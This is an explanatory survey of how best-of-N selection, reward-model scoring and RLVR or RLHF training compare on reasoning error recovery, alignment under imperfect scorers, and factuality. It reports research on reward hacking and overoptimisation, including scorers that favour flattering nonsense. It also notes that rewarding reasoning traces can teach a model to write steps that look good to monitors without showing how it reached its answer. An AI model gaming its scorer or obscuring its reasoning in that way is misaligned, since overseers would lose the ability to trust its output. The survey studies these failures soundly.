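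They also tested five larger models on 100 of their traces, each with seven to ten steps. Gemini 3.1, the best of the five, classified 94.1% of steps correctly but found the first error only 82.5% of the time. For GPT-5, the figures were 86.6% and 57.5%. Finding the first error is harder because a model has to accept every correct step before the error and then reject the wrong one. A scorer can therefore be useful for choosing among whole traces but too unreliable for deciding where to cut one.

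### Training a model to turn back

A model that repairs its own traces doesn't need a separate scorer at inference time, but it has to learn when to give up on an approach. Wei and Kim (2026) prove in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* that reinforcement learning can teach this, whereas imitating perfect solutions does not.

The task is to find a path through a maze. The path starts at a source and reaches a fork with W branches. Each branch has K stages in a row, with L parallel edges across each stage, and the target is at the end of one branch. The model picks each move based only on the edge it has just crossed and the direction it was going. It does not use the target named in the prompt, so it often enters a wrong branch and has to come back.

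The SFT examples are shortest paths to the target, which contain only forward moves. SFT therefore teaches the model to keep going forward but doesn't change its behaviour on the way back. At the near end of each stage, a returning model has L edges that lead forward again and one that leads further back. With L = 5, it continues back one time in six. Otherwise, it turns around and goes all the way to the dead end again.

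RLVR rewards the model for reaching the target and subtracts a penalty for each move, so when the model's own attempts run into dead ends, long detours earn less. Wei and Kim prove that the model learns to go straight back to the fork. Ignoring constant factors, the expected number of moves is then W · K, compared with W · L^K after SFT. In their simulation with W = 15, K = 15 and L = 5, the RLVR model needed 900 moves. For the same maze, W · L^K is about 460 billion.

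Two other results in the paper show that the gap has more to do with the training examples than with SFT itself. A base model trained to imitate the RLVR model's traces, including the retreats, also needs about W · K moves. A search program that stops the SFT model from crossing the same edge twice in the same direction cuts the number of moves to about W · K · L, which in this maze is only five times as many as the RLVR model needs.

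The theorem doesn't cover restarting, which would close the gap completely. The SFT model follows a random branch to its end in 32 moves and finds the target once in 15 attempts. A system that checks the end of each path and starts over would need about 480 moves on average, fewer than the RLVR model because it never has to walk back. Restarting loses little progress in this maze, only the single move to the fork. Repair becomes more valuable when a long, difficult stretch of correct reasoning comes before the error.

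### Whether models recover from planted errors

Earlier language models were poor at revising their own work. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) cites findings that such models often changed right answers to wrong ones without outside feedback. They could fix an error if told where it was, but struggled to find the first error themselves. SCoRe, a 2024 method, used reinforcement learning to train models to correct their first answer in a second attempt.

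Reasoning models are much better at locating errors, and they also revise their steps before giving a first answer. In von Recum and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's o3 found the first error in multi-step arithmetic 91% of the time, compared with 44% for GPT-4. To test whether models also recover from errors while reasoning, the researchers planted errors in nine open-weight models' traces for 600 competition problems that all nine had solved. They cut each trace at five points, between 10% and 90% of its length, altered the text there and had the same model continue eight times. A model passed if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer.

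In one problem, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a number 12 less than nine times the original. (The answer is 64, since 564 = 576 − 12.) The researchers inserted a false claim that nine times any two-digit number is always 10 less than the number with a 5 in front. The model continued, "Wait, no, that's not quite right", went back to the wording of the problem and set up the correct equation.

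Most models passed nearly all such tests, though the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worse. Errors planted early did more harm than later ones. The two strongest models, EXAONE-Deep-32B and QwQ-32B, stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps with some reasoning between them. At recovery rates like these, continuing a flawed trace is much more likely to succeed than in the 2% example.

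Repair also added fairly little text. For eight of the nine models measured, a planted wrong step made the trace between 9% and 32% longer, whereas sampling a second candidate would roughly double the text generated. The exception was Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, whose traces became almost five times as long, but this also happened when the inserted step was correct.

Three features of the experiment probably make recovery look easier than it is in ordinary use:

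- Every model could already solve every problem. A model that makes a mistake because it doesn't know a formula has no correct method to return to.
- The errors came from another model. A model that misreads a question may misread it again when it checks its work.
- Some of the planted steps may not have been wrong. The example the paper prints for this type of change says that the new number is 500 plus the original, and 12 less than nine times the original. Both statements are true.

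*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a stricter method for inserting errors. GPT-5 receives the question and the correct answer, writes the start of a solution with an arithmetic mistake at the earliest plausible calculation, and stops immediately after the mistake.

Studies that mislead the model from the start reach less favourable conclusions. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) took a correct concluding argument, changed its result by 1 or 10, and gave it to the model as its first step. Performance dropped significantly, and the paper concludes that people have overestimated models' ability to correct themselves. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) found that models struggled to recover when they were started with unhelpful thoughts. These tests may be harder because the model has written no sound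 reasoning of its own to return to, and because a complete argument for a wrong answer is more convincing than one stray step.

#### What recovery depends on

Recovery seems to depend partly on expressions of doubt such as "wait" or "let me check". In unaltered traces, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt, and the share rose sharply after a planted error. When von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the trace without changing its content, the share in the text that followed fell to about 8%. Accuracy fell more consistently than after any of the other changes, even though paraphrasing adds no error. A scorer that gives higher scores to confident, tidy traces could therefore discourage the expressions of doubt that help a model correct its mistakes, particularly if developers also use it for training.

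Adding the word "Wait" after a wrong step inserted into the trace raised the pass rate on logic problems by less than one percentage point, probably because most models already recovered without it. It helped far more, by up to 20.5 points, when the inserted text was the start of an unrelated line of thought.

The model that continues the trace matters more than the one that began it. QwQ-32B passed 97.1% of the tests when it continued altered traces from the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The small model passed 67.1% when it continued traces from QwQ-32B, about the same as with its own traces. A system could therefore have a small model draft the trace and switch to a stronger one if a scorer detects a problem, provided the stronger model can repair the draft.

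### Writing a new answer from several candidates

A system can also repair errors by combining candidates. One way is to break the candidates into steps and build a new trace from the good ones. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) describes a method that keeps steps shared by many candidates and removes those that few share, on the assumption that most candidates won't make the same mistake. Another way is to give all the candidates to a language model and have it write a new answer.

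Both go beyond selection, because they can produce a trace that no candidate contains. Suppose one candidate for Henry's trip correctly places the second stop at mile 45 but miscalculates 45 − 20 as 35. Another misplaces the second stop at mile 40 but correctly subtracts the position of the first, getting 40 − 20 = 20. Both answers are wrong, so best-of-N fails even with a perfect scorer. A model that takes the position from the first candidate and the correct subtraction method from the second gets 45 − 20 = 25.

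Accuracy can therefore exceed coverage, so the rule that final accuracy equals coverage times conversion no longer applies. Suppose a solution has ten steps, and each candidate gets each step right 80% of the time, independently of the others. With 15 candidates, at least one gets all ten steps right 82% of the time, which is the most that selection could achieve. If the system could line up the steps and take a majority vote on each one, all ten would be right 96% of the time.

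Real candidates rarely match step for step because they use different methods, and a step that is right in one solution may make no sense in another. Their errors also aren't independent. If most candidates put Henry's second stop at mile 35, a method that keeps widely shared steps will keep the mistake and may discard the correct step.

Rewriting an answer can also introduce new errors. If every candidate is right, any selector returns a right answer, but a model that writes a new one may still make a mistake. A system could guard against this by adding the new answer to the pool and returning whichever answer scores highest. It could then return an original candidate when the rewrite is worse, as long as the scorer rates the rewrite lower.

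## What happens to alignment when the scorer is imperfect

A developer can check a scorer for maths problems against an answer key, but most requests, such as help with a difficult letter, don't have one. For these, the scorer is usually a *reward model*, which a developer trains on people's choices between pairs of responses. Selecting with a reward model, or training against it, produces responses that score highly. *Alignment* in these studies means that people also want those responses, and every way of measuring it leaves something out.

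### What the measures miss

The usual measure is the *win rate*, the share of comparisons in which a human or a strong language model prefers the system's response to a reference response. It records which response was better but not by how much. If a system's responses are slightly better than the reference 99% of the time and dangerous the other 1%, its win rate is 99%. The judge's tastes, such as a preference for long answers, also affect the result.

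Human judgements are expensive, so some researchers use a large reward model's ratings as the ground truth instead. This "gold" model can rate millions of responses and measure how much better one is than another, but it can't reveal faults that it shares with the scorer being tested.

A third approach is to count harmful outputs on a set of risky prompts. A model that refuses every request gets a perfect result, and the count misses any harm the prompts don't provoke.

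Several experiments on selection use mathematics benchmarks and check answers against the answer key. They show clearly when a scorer has led the system to choose a wrong answer, but they are weak evidence about helpfulness or harm.

### How an overrated response comes to win

Suppose 99% of a model's responses have a true quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the scorer rates them correctly. The other 1% are flattering nonsense with a true quality of 0, but the scorer rates each of them 1.1. Best-of-N returns nonsense whenever the candidates include any, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^N. Otherwise it returns the best of N ordinary responses, which has an average quality of N/(N + 1).

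| Candidates | Nonsense returned | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| 64 | 47% | 1.04 | 0.52 |
| 256 | 92% | 1.09 | 0.08 |

As the number of candidates grows, the average score keeps rising, but true quality peaks at nine or ten candidates and then falls. With 64 candidates, the system is barely better than with one. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value and so pays too much.

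Training against the same scorer produces a similar rise and fall in true quality. Under the reweighting formula for reinforcement learning, true quality in this example peaks at about 0.75, when β is 0.16 and 11% of the trained model's output is nonsense. The peak is lower than with best-of-N because training responds to the size of the scores, while best-of-N uses only their order. If the scorer gave nonsense a 2 instead of 1.1, best-of-N would return the same responses, but a model trained at the same β would write nonsense 97% of the time.

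### Fitted curves for selection and training

The classic measurements come from OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller "proxy" scorers, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model against each proxy, by either best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and tracked how the gold-standard model scored the results.

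With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, these curves fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-N: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the scorer and differ between the two methods. The α term describes the initial gain, and the β term, which is unrelated to the KL penalty, describes the damage from over-optimisation. Best-of-N peaks at d = α/(2β), and its gain disappears at twice that distance. If α were four times β, the peak would come at 4 nats, or about 150 candidates, and the gain would disappear at 16 nats, or about 24 million. The researchers proposed the best-of-N curve from data on up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

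As KL divergence increased, best-of-N both gained and lost true quality faster than reinforcement learning. This is weak evidence about which method is safer, because divergence grows so differently in the two. It grows with the logarithm of N in best-of-N, while in reinforcement learning it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

Comparing the methods at the same proxy score is more informative. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores than best-of-N, but its gold score eventually peaked higher. In this experiment, training therefore achieved higher true quality with the same imperfect scorer, provided it was stopped at the right time.

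A penalty on KL divergence raised the proxy score that training could reach at a given divergence but left the gold score at that divergence unchanged, so the penalty acted like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

They also show that random noise in the scorer can't by itself explain the falls. If a score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, a response that scores two points above average has a true quality one point above average, on average. Noise of this kind shrinks the gains but never reverses them. A fall requires a different kind of noise or some other failure, such as errors concentrated among the highest-rated responses, as in the invented example.

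#### What later work added

Training without a separate scorer, as in DPO, doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods' win rates also rise and then fall. The curve Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for response length during training changed the trade-off between win rate and divergence, but it didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

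The training run appears to be going well while this happens. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes the usual pattern, in which the training reward keeps rising while scores on separate evaluations peak and then decline. Typical symptoms are long, confident answers that are no more helpful, and repeated rare tokens that happen to get high scores.

The 2022 curves didn't give a clear rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one by treating the true quality of responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of m such draws is about σ · √(2 log m) above average. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so they can't point to anything much better than the best of 2M. The gain from any method, trained or selected, is therefore at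 most

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where K is the KL divergence in nats and p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. With p = 1%, 10,000 comparisons support a divergence of about 5.3 nats and a gain of 3.3σ. Ten times as much data supports 7.6 nats and 3.9σ, a ceiling only 20% higher. Moving further from the initial model than the data supports can't raise the ceiling, and it gives the scorer's errors more opportunity to do harm.

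The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in gold score, for best-of-N and for reweighting responses by their scores. This supports the square-root-of-a-logarithm shape, although neither method trains the model.

### Direct comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness

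In an early comparison, Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports Elo ratings, a chess-style scale computed from pairwise preferences, for a 52-billion-parameter model using best-of-N sampling. Helpfulness improved steadily as the number of candidates increased from 1 to 4, 16 and 64. Models trained with reinforcement learning, writing one response per prompt, seemed to do about as well as best-of-64 or better.

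The researchers call this a very rough comparison, because the best-of-N experiments used an earlier model, different data and a scorer trained only on helpfulness. They put the divergence of best-of-64 at log 64, about 4.2 nats, but the usual formula gives 3.2. If the comparison holds, a trained model matched selection with about one sixty-fourth of the compute to generate each response, not counting the compute used for training.

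The clearest results on harmlessness concern training combined with selection. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model on weighted mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness. One set of models maximised the average reward of a single response, and another maximised the reward of the best of four responses. All had a target divergence of 0.1 nats from the initial model.

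With one response, the models trained for best-of-4 didn't beat the ordinary ones. When a selector chose among four responses, they achieved better combinations of helpfulness and harmlessness. These scores came from reward models, so people might not agree with them. The models' divergence from the initial model was equal only before selection. Selecting the best of four can add as much as 0.64 nats, over six times the divergence from training, so selection may have moved the output further from the initial model than training did. Balashankar and colleagues' gains in best-of-4 win rates also came from training that accounted for selection.

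None of these experiments compares selection alone with training alone on the rate of harmful outputs, at equal divergence or equal computation. A comparison at equal divergence would also be hard to interpret. Gao and colleagues point out that a model can change in ways that increase divergence without affecting either score, while a tiny, targeted change can alter its behaviour substantially.

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) found large differences in response length that the estimated divergence didn't reflect, and presents this as an advantage for best-of-N. Training with a KL penalty optimises against an estimate of the divergence and can exploit errors in that estimate, whereas best-of-N limits the divergence without estimating it.

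### When best-of-N is the best use of a scorer

Even a developer who has decided to select has to choose how. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how close any selection method can get to a good target model if the scorer is imperfect. They measure the scorer's error by ε, the square root of its average squared error on the base model's responses. They measure how far away the target is by

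C = average of π*(y) / π_base(y), with y drawn from the target model π*.

C is called the coverage coefficient, but it differs from coverage in the sense of pass@k. If the target is the base model restricted to its correct answers, and the base model is correct a tenth of the time, C is 10.

Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with rewards between 0 and 1, best-of-N falls short of the target by at most

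C/N + ε · √N.

The first term shrinks because a good candidate is more likely to appear as N grows. The second grows because best-of-N can multiply a response's probability by up to N, even if the scorer badly overrates it. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.20 at 100 candidates, 0.33 at 1,000 and 1.0 at 10,000, which is no guarantee. Its lowest value is 0.19, at about 160 candidates. The theoretical limit for all selection methods, again without constants, is ε · √C, or 0.03.

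Let ε be the scorer's error. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases best-of-N can't get its shortfall below roughly ε^(2/3), whatever N is, while a better method can reach roughly ε. If ε is 0.001, best-of-N would fall short by about 0.01 and the better method by about 0.001.

Best-of-N is nearly optimal if no response is much more than C times as likely under the target as under the base model. Right-or-wrong rewards meet this condition because the target raises the probability of every right answer by the same factor. With graded rewards, such as the quality of an essay or a proof, the target may raise the probability of a few excellent responses by a factor far above the average.

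#### Selecting with pessimism

N has two jobs in best-of-N. A large N finds good responses, and a small N limits the damage from overrated ones. Huang and colleagues' method, *InferenceTimePessimism*, gives the second job to a separate setting, β:

1. Sample N responses and score them.
2. Find the cutoff λ at which the average of max(0, (score − λ)/β) over the responses is 1. This quantity is the response's weight.
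3. Go through the responses and accept each one with a probability proportional to its weight. Return the first one accepted, or a fresh sample if none is.

Suppose four responses score 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and β is 0.2. The cutoff is then 0.47, and the method returns them roughly 54%, 42%, 4% and 0% of the time. Best-of-N would always return the first, and a smaller β brings the method closer to that.

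The weights maximize reward minus a chi-squared penalty, which grows with the square of the ratio between new and old probabilities. They rise linearly with the score, whereas the optimal weights under a KL penalty rise exponentially. No response can become more than about 1/β times as likely as before, however large N is, so adding candidates can't push the result below a fixed guarantee.

The table shows the change in accuracy, in per cent, relative to one sample from Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini. Best-of-N used 8,192 candidates, and MMLU here means the benchmark's mathematics and chemistry questions.

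| Scorer | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, pessimism | MMLU, best-of-N | MMLU, pessimism | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B | −5.6 | +0.9 | −5.6 | −0.7 | +3.3 | +3.4 |
| Gemma-RM, 2B | +4.1 | +5.6 | +7.6 | +14.3 | +15.4 | +18.4 |
| Llama-RM, 3B | +12.1 | +12.0 | +25.4 | +24.5 | +41.7 | +41.5 |
| ArmoRM, 7B | +13.1 | +12.4 | +16.2 | +21.1 | +21.7 | +26.7 |

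With the weakest scorer, selecting among 8,192 candidates made GSM8K answers worse than not selecting at all. Pessimism prevented this. With the Llama scorer, selection worked about equally well with and without pessimism. Most of the other differences are within statistical uncertainty.

The comparison also favours pessimism, because the researchers used the best β for each combination but kept N at 8,192 for best-of-N. They suspect the differences are small because the rewards are right-or-wrong, and their theory predicts that a well-chosen N is enough for such rewards.

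#### Why win rate changes the verdict

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that average reward is the wrong target for most conversation and writing, because people compare responses and never assign them a true number. Squared error is an odd measure of a scorer's accuracy for the same reason, since doubling every score changes the error but not the response that best-of-N returns.

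They judge a system by its win rate against the base model, counting ties as half. They judge a scorer by ε_pw, which is how often it disagrees with the truth about which of two base-model responses is better. The shortfall in win rate is then at most about

N · ε_pw + E_N,

again without constants and logarithms. E_M is the probability in the target model that exceeds M times the base model's probability for the same responses. It measures how much of the target's behaviour is too rare in the base model for M samples to reproduce. Sriraman and Block prove that no selection method can do better in general than the lowest value of M · ε_pw + E_M over all M. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N comes within a logarithmic factor of this.

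The verdict changes because of rare responses that the scorer badly misjudges. Huang and colleagues' worst cases depend on these responses, which can have a large effect on average reward. In a win rate, each one counts as a single loss, however bad it is. Best-of-N is therefore close to optimal if the goal is for people to prefer the response more often, but this result is much less reassuring if the concern is a rare response that does serious harm.

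Too many candidates still cause reward hacking under win rate, because the first term grows with N. The paper's remedy is to sample N responses and return a random one from the top N/M by score. With N = 1,000 and M = 10, the method returns one of the 100 highest-scoring responses. In the earlier example, 1% of responses are nonsense, so nonsense makes up 10% of the responses the method picks from. As N grows, true quality levels off at about 0.86 without falling, while best-of-N peaks at 0.82.

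This variant is much simpler than InferenceTimePessimism, which Sriraman and Block prove can do worse by an arbitrarily large factor when the goal is win rate. But the variant still requires choosing M, and Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the usual choice where steady improvement with N isn't essential.

### Setting the strength of selection

These results all depend on a setting that the developer must choose without knowing the scorer's true error. Khalaf and colleagues estimate this setting from data. They prove that, under common assumptions, true quality has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Although their theorem is called "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", it doesn't show that every scorer will fail, because it allows quality to rise throughout.

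A single peak is easy to find. Their algorithm, *HedgeTune*, works as follows:

1. Collect responses that have both a score from the scorer and a true rating, perhaps from a stronger but expensive model.
2. Replace each score by u, the share of responses that score lower, and record the true rating r(u) at each level of u.
3. Find the strength at which a small increase no longer changes average true quality.

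For best-of-N, average true quality is the integral of r(u) · N · u^(N−1) from 0 to 1. Setting its derivative to zero gives

∫ r(u) · (1 + N · log u) · u^(N−1) du = 0.

For the flattering nonsense, the solution is N = 9.5, which matches the peak in the table.

HedgeTune can also set the strength of two other selection rules. *Soft best-of-N* returns each candidate with a probability proportional to e^(λ · score), so the choice is nearly random when λ is small and nearly the same as best-of-N when λ is large. *Best-of-Poisson* draws a number from a Poisson distribution, generates that many candidates plus one, and returns the one with the highest score.

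Best-of-Poisson is useful for comparing selection with training because, if the scores are spread evenly, its output is almost the same as the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. At the same average score, their divergences differ by at most 0.007 nats. A developer could use it to preview how different amounts of training against a scorer would affect true quality, without training a model for each one. The preview would be approximate, since real training runs can depart from the ideal.

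Khalaf and colleagues first tested the method on 60,000 responses to a single prompt, using a scorer deliberately made wrong about its top-rated responses. When the scorer was wrong about only the top 5%, soft best-of-N with a well-chosen λ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N, starting at around 50 candidates.

They then trained scorers with 44 million parameters on between 10,000 and 80,000 preference pairs labelled by a stronger "gold" reward model. In some runs, a quarter of the labels were wrong. Each scorer rated 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Where reward hacking occurred, tuning found the selection strength at which the gold model's reward peaked. In some runs, the scorer disagreed with the gold model so consistently that the best strength was zero, meaning a response was returned without any selection.

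The need for true ratings is the main limitation, though Khalaf and colleagues note that trial and error on preference data can also find a good setting. Using one setting for all prompts is a compromise, since the scorer may be reliable on recipes but poor on medical questions.

#### Adding the model's own confidence

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, extend this approach by combining the scorer with the base model's probabilities. They aim for the distribution

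π(y) ∝ π_base(y)^α · e^(β · score).

The first factor is the power distribution from Karan and Du's sampler, which "tempers" the base model, and the second "tilts" it towards traces the scorer rates highly. If the scorer is poor, calibration can reduce β so that selection depends more on the model's confidence. It can also make β negative, which helps when the scorer is so consistently wrong that higher scores usually go to worse traces.

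The experiment used ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions with pictures, and artificial scorers of known accuracy. The base model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, answered 63.4% of questions correctly with sampling and 66.1% with greedy decoding. With β held at zero or above, accuracy fell back to about these levels as the scorer got worse, whereas a system that always followed the scorer would have become as inaccurate as the scorer. When scorer accuracy was below about 40%, roughly the level of random guessing, a negative β raised the system's accuracy again.

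SLOP (*sharpened logarithmic opinion pool*) applies the same idea with several models. One small model generates up to 200 candidates, four models rate them by the probability each model assigns to them, and 200 calibration questions determine the weight of each rating. The table shows GSM8K accuracy in per cent, averaged over different numbers of candidates.

| Model writing the candidates | One sample | Best version of best-of-N | SLOP, top candidate |
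|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 59.4 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 63.2 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 75.5 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.5 | 84.3 |

For the first two models, calibration gave by far the largest weight to Phi-3.5-mini, the strongest of the four, so much of the gain probably comes from using a better model to choose among a weaker one's answers. When Phi generated the candidates, SLOP did no better than best-of-N. Wang and colleagues left tests of harmlessness, toxicity and resistance to attack for future work.

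### What remains in the weights

Best-of-N leaves the model's weights unchanged, as Lambert stresses, so a scorer that rewards flattery affects only the responses it selects. Training with the same scorer carries the flattery into every later use of the model, including tasks nobody would have used that scorer for.

Selecting responses with a corrected scorer can still help a model that has learned to exploit the original scorer's fault, as long as the model still produces some good responses. If training has raised flattering nonsense from 1% to 60% of the output, a set of ten candidates will include an ordinary response 99% of the time. If training has raised it to 99.9%, the set will include an ordinary response only 1% of the time, which is too rare for selection to make up for the training.

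Because selection leaves the weights unchanged, anyone who runs the model without the selector gets the base model's responses, including harmful ones. If training has actually made harmful responses rarer, they remain rarer without a selector.

Rewarding the reasoning trace during training can also make it less informative to people or programs that monitor the model, because the model may learn to write steps that score well whether or not they show how it reached its answer.

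## Whether each makes reasoning factually consistent

A program can check a maths answer against a key, but no key exists for a short biography or an explanation of how vaccines work. Researchers instead check whether the text's statements are true, whether a source, such as a web page or the question itself, supports them, and whether they contradict one another. A trace that puts Henry's second stop at mile 35 and works everything else out from there is internally consistent but contradicts the question. A *hallucination* is a plausible statement that is false or has no support, and studies differ on which they count.

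An answer can be supported by a quoted source and still be false. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz et al., 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind system that answers a question and quotes a web page as evidence. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. It also answered that firemen burn down houses containing controversial books, based on a page about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, human raters judged 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported by the quote, but only 22.2% were true and informative. The underlying model, Gopher, scored about the same (21.2%) without quoting anything. More of Gopher's answers were true (31.0% against 22.4%), but fewer were informative. Adding quotes and picking the highest-rated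 of 16 candidates therefore did not make the answers more truthful.

### Scoring a text claim by claim

FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore are standard tools for scoring long answers, and they work in similar ways. A language model splits the answer into single claims, a search finds evidence, and a language model decides whether the evidence supports each claim. *Precision* is the share of claims that pass.

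Scoring answers by precision alone favors those that make few claims. An answer with three claims, all correct, has a precision of 100%, while one with ten claims, eight of them correct, has a precision of 80%, even though it gives the reader more than twice as many correct facts.

Precision also doesn't measure whether a response answers the user's question. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from early experiments in which a model was asked who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney, added that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

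Length matters even more when a study counts whole answers instead of claims, because errors then compound as they do over the steps of a trace. At 95% accuracy per claim, an answer with fifty claims is entirely right only 8% of the time. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) reports that when the prompt asked for at most 256 tokens, the share of answers labelled as hallucinated fell from 83.6% to 12.3% for one instruction-tuned model and from 72.8% to 14.8% for another. It fell only from 92.9% to 90.4% for a base model that didn't follow the length instruction. The models had the same knowledge in both measurements, although the labels contain errors because GPT-5 mini assigned them from its own knowledge.

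*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) uses another definition of hallucination rate, the share of responses that GPT-4o-mini scores below 5 out of 10. Hallucination rates from different studies therefore can't be compared without checking how each study defines them.

### Choosing the most factual candidate

Long answers rule out an ordinary majority vote, but a system can hold the vote over claims instead. Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering*, use this procedure:

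1. Sample several answers to the same question and treat each sentence as one claim.
2. Group sentences with similar meanings, using a small model that turns sentences into vectors.
3. Give a sentence +1 if its group contains at least two sentences, and −1 otherwise.
4. Add up these points for each answer and return the answer with the highest total.

An answer with two shared sentences and one that appears nowhere else scores 1. With 30 answers per question, the grouping took 3.3 seconds, while verifying the sentences with GPT-4 took 922 seconds. The vote is fast because it doesn't involve looking anything up, and it measures only how much the model's answers agree with one another.

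An *entailment scorer* assesses whether a given passage supports a claim. GopherCite's scorer is similar because it takes the question, answer and quote as input, but not the rest of the document. Sparrow, another DeepMind system (*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, 2022), generates four responses without evidence and four based on search results, then returns the highest-rated. Its scorer gives higher ratings to factual claims with evidence and lower ratings when the evidence is weak or unnecessary, so selection also determines whether the system cites anything. Retrieval-backed checks such as VeriScore search for new evidence on each claim, but the original VeriScore takes about two minutes per answer.

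#### How fast the error falls

*Reranking Laws for Language Generation* (Farinhas, Li and Martins, 2024) works out how the error rate depends on the number of candidates, N. Let ε be the chance that a single candidate is unacceptable, for example because it contains a hallucination. If errors are independent and the scorer is perfect, the system's error rate is ε^N, by the same reasoning as for pass@k. Five candidates would then reduce a 20% error rate to 0.03%.

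They also model imperfect scorers. In one version, the scorer returns the best candidate most often, and each candidate further down the true ranking is r times as likely to be returned as the one above it. The error is then

([r · (1 − ε) + ε]^N − r^N) / (1 − r^N),

which still falls exponentially towards zero. But a scorer can be better than random and never get there. If its chance of returning a candidate falls in a straight line from the best to the worst, the error levels off at about ε².

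Candidates from the same model are rarely independent. Farinhas and colleagues model this by letting the error rate vary between questions according to a Beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1. With a perfect scorer, the error then falls only as a power of N. The table applies these models to a system whose single answers are wrong 20% of the time. The last row adds a case where every candidate is wrong on 5% of the questions.

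| Scorer and errors | 5 candidates | 10 candidates | 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect, independent errors | 0.03% | 0.00001% | practically 0 |
| Imperfect with r = 0.5, independent errors | 4.8% | 0.5% | practically 0 |
| Straight-line scorer, independent errors | 9.3% | 6.9% | 4.3% |
| Perfect, error rates from Beta(0.2, 0.8) | 5.9% | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| Perfect, 5% of questions always wrong | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

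With five candidates, a perfect scorer loses about as much when errors are dependent as an imperfect scorer loses when they are independent. Farinhas and colleagues tested their laws on code generation and medical translation. Several applications were better fitted by a model of a weaker scorer than the r = 0.5 one, in which bad choices are more frequent and error declines more slowly.

#### When every candidate shares the mistake

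Factual errors are especially likely to recur across samples. *WebGPT* (2021), which describes an OpenAI system that searches the web before answering, uses the term "imitative falsehoods" for false statements that a model's training objective encourages, such as common misconceptions. Drawing more samples doesn't remove these errors, because the model learned them from what people write.

Suppose 80% of a model's answers say that people use only a tenth of their brains. One sample is right 20% of the time, but a majority of 15 samples is right only 0.4% of the time. If agreement is used to measure confidence, the false claim also gets the highest confidence. The claim vote gives the false sentence +1 wherever it appears and marks a lone correct sentence as a probable hallucination.

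Looking things up can break the agreement. GopherCite correctly answered this question with "all of it" because its search had found an article debunking the myth. This works only where someone has published the correction. Menick and colleagues point out that there is no page stating that Red Bull can't make wings grow, so the model has nothing to quote for a true answer. WebGPT sometimes quoted highly unreliable pages, including to support the claim that thinking can make wishes come true.

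### Training on factual scores

The same scores can be used for training. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues score every claim in a model's answers, either against reference texts or by the model's own confidence. They then use DPO to train the model to prefer the answer with the higher average score in each pair. According to *Ever* (2023), in the reference-based version the model writes ten answers per prompt and trains on all 45 pairs, ranked by FActScore.

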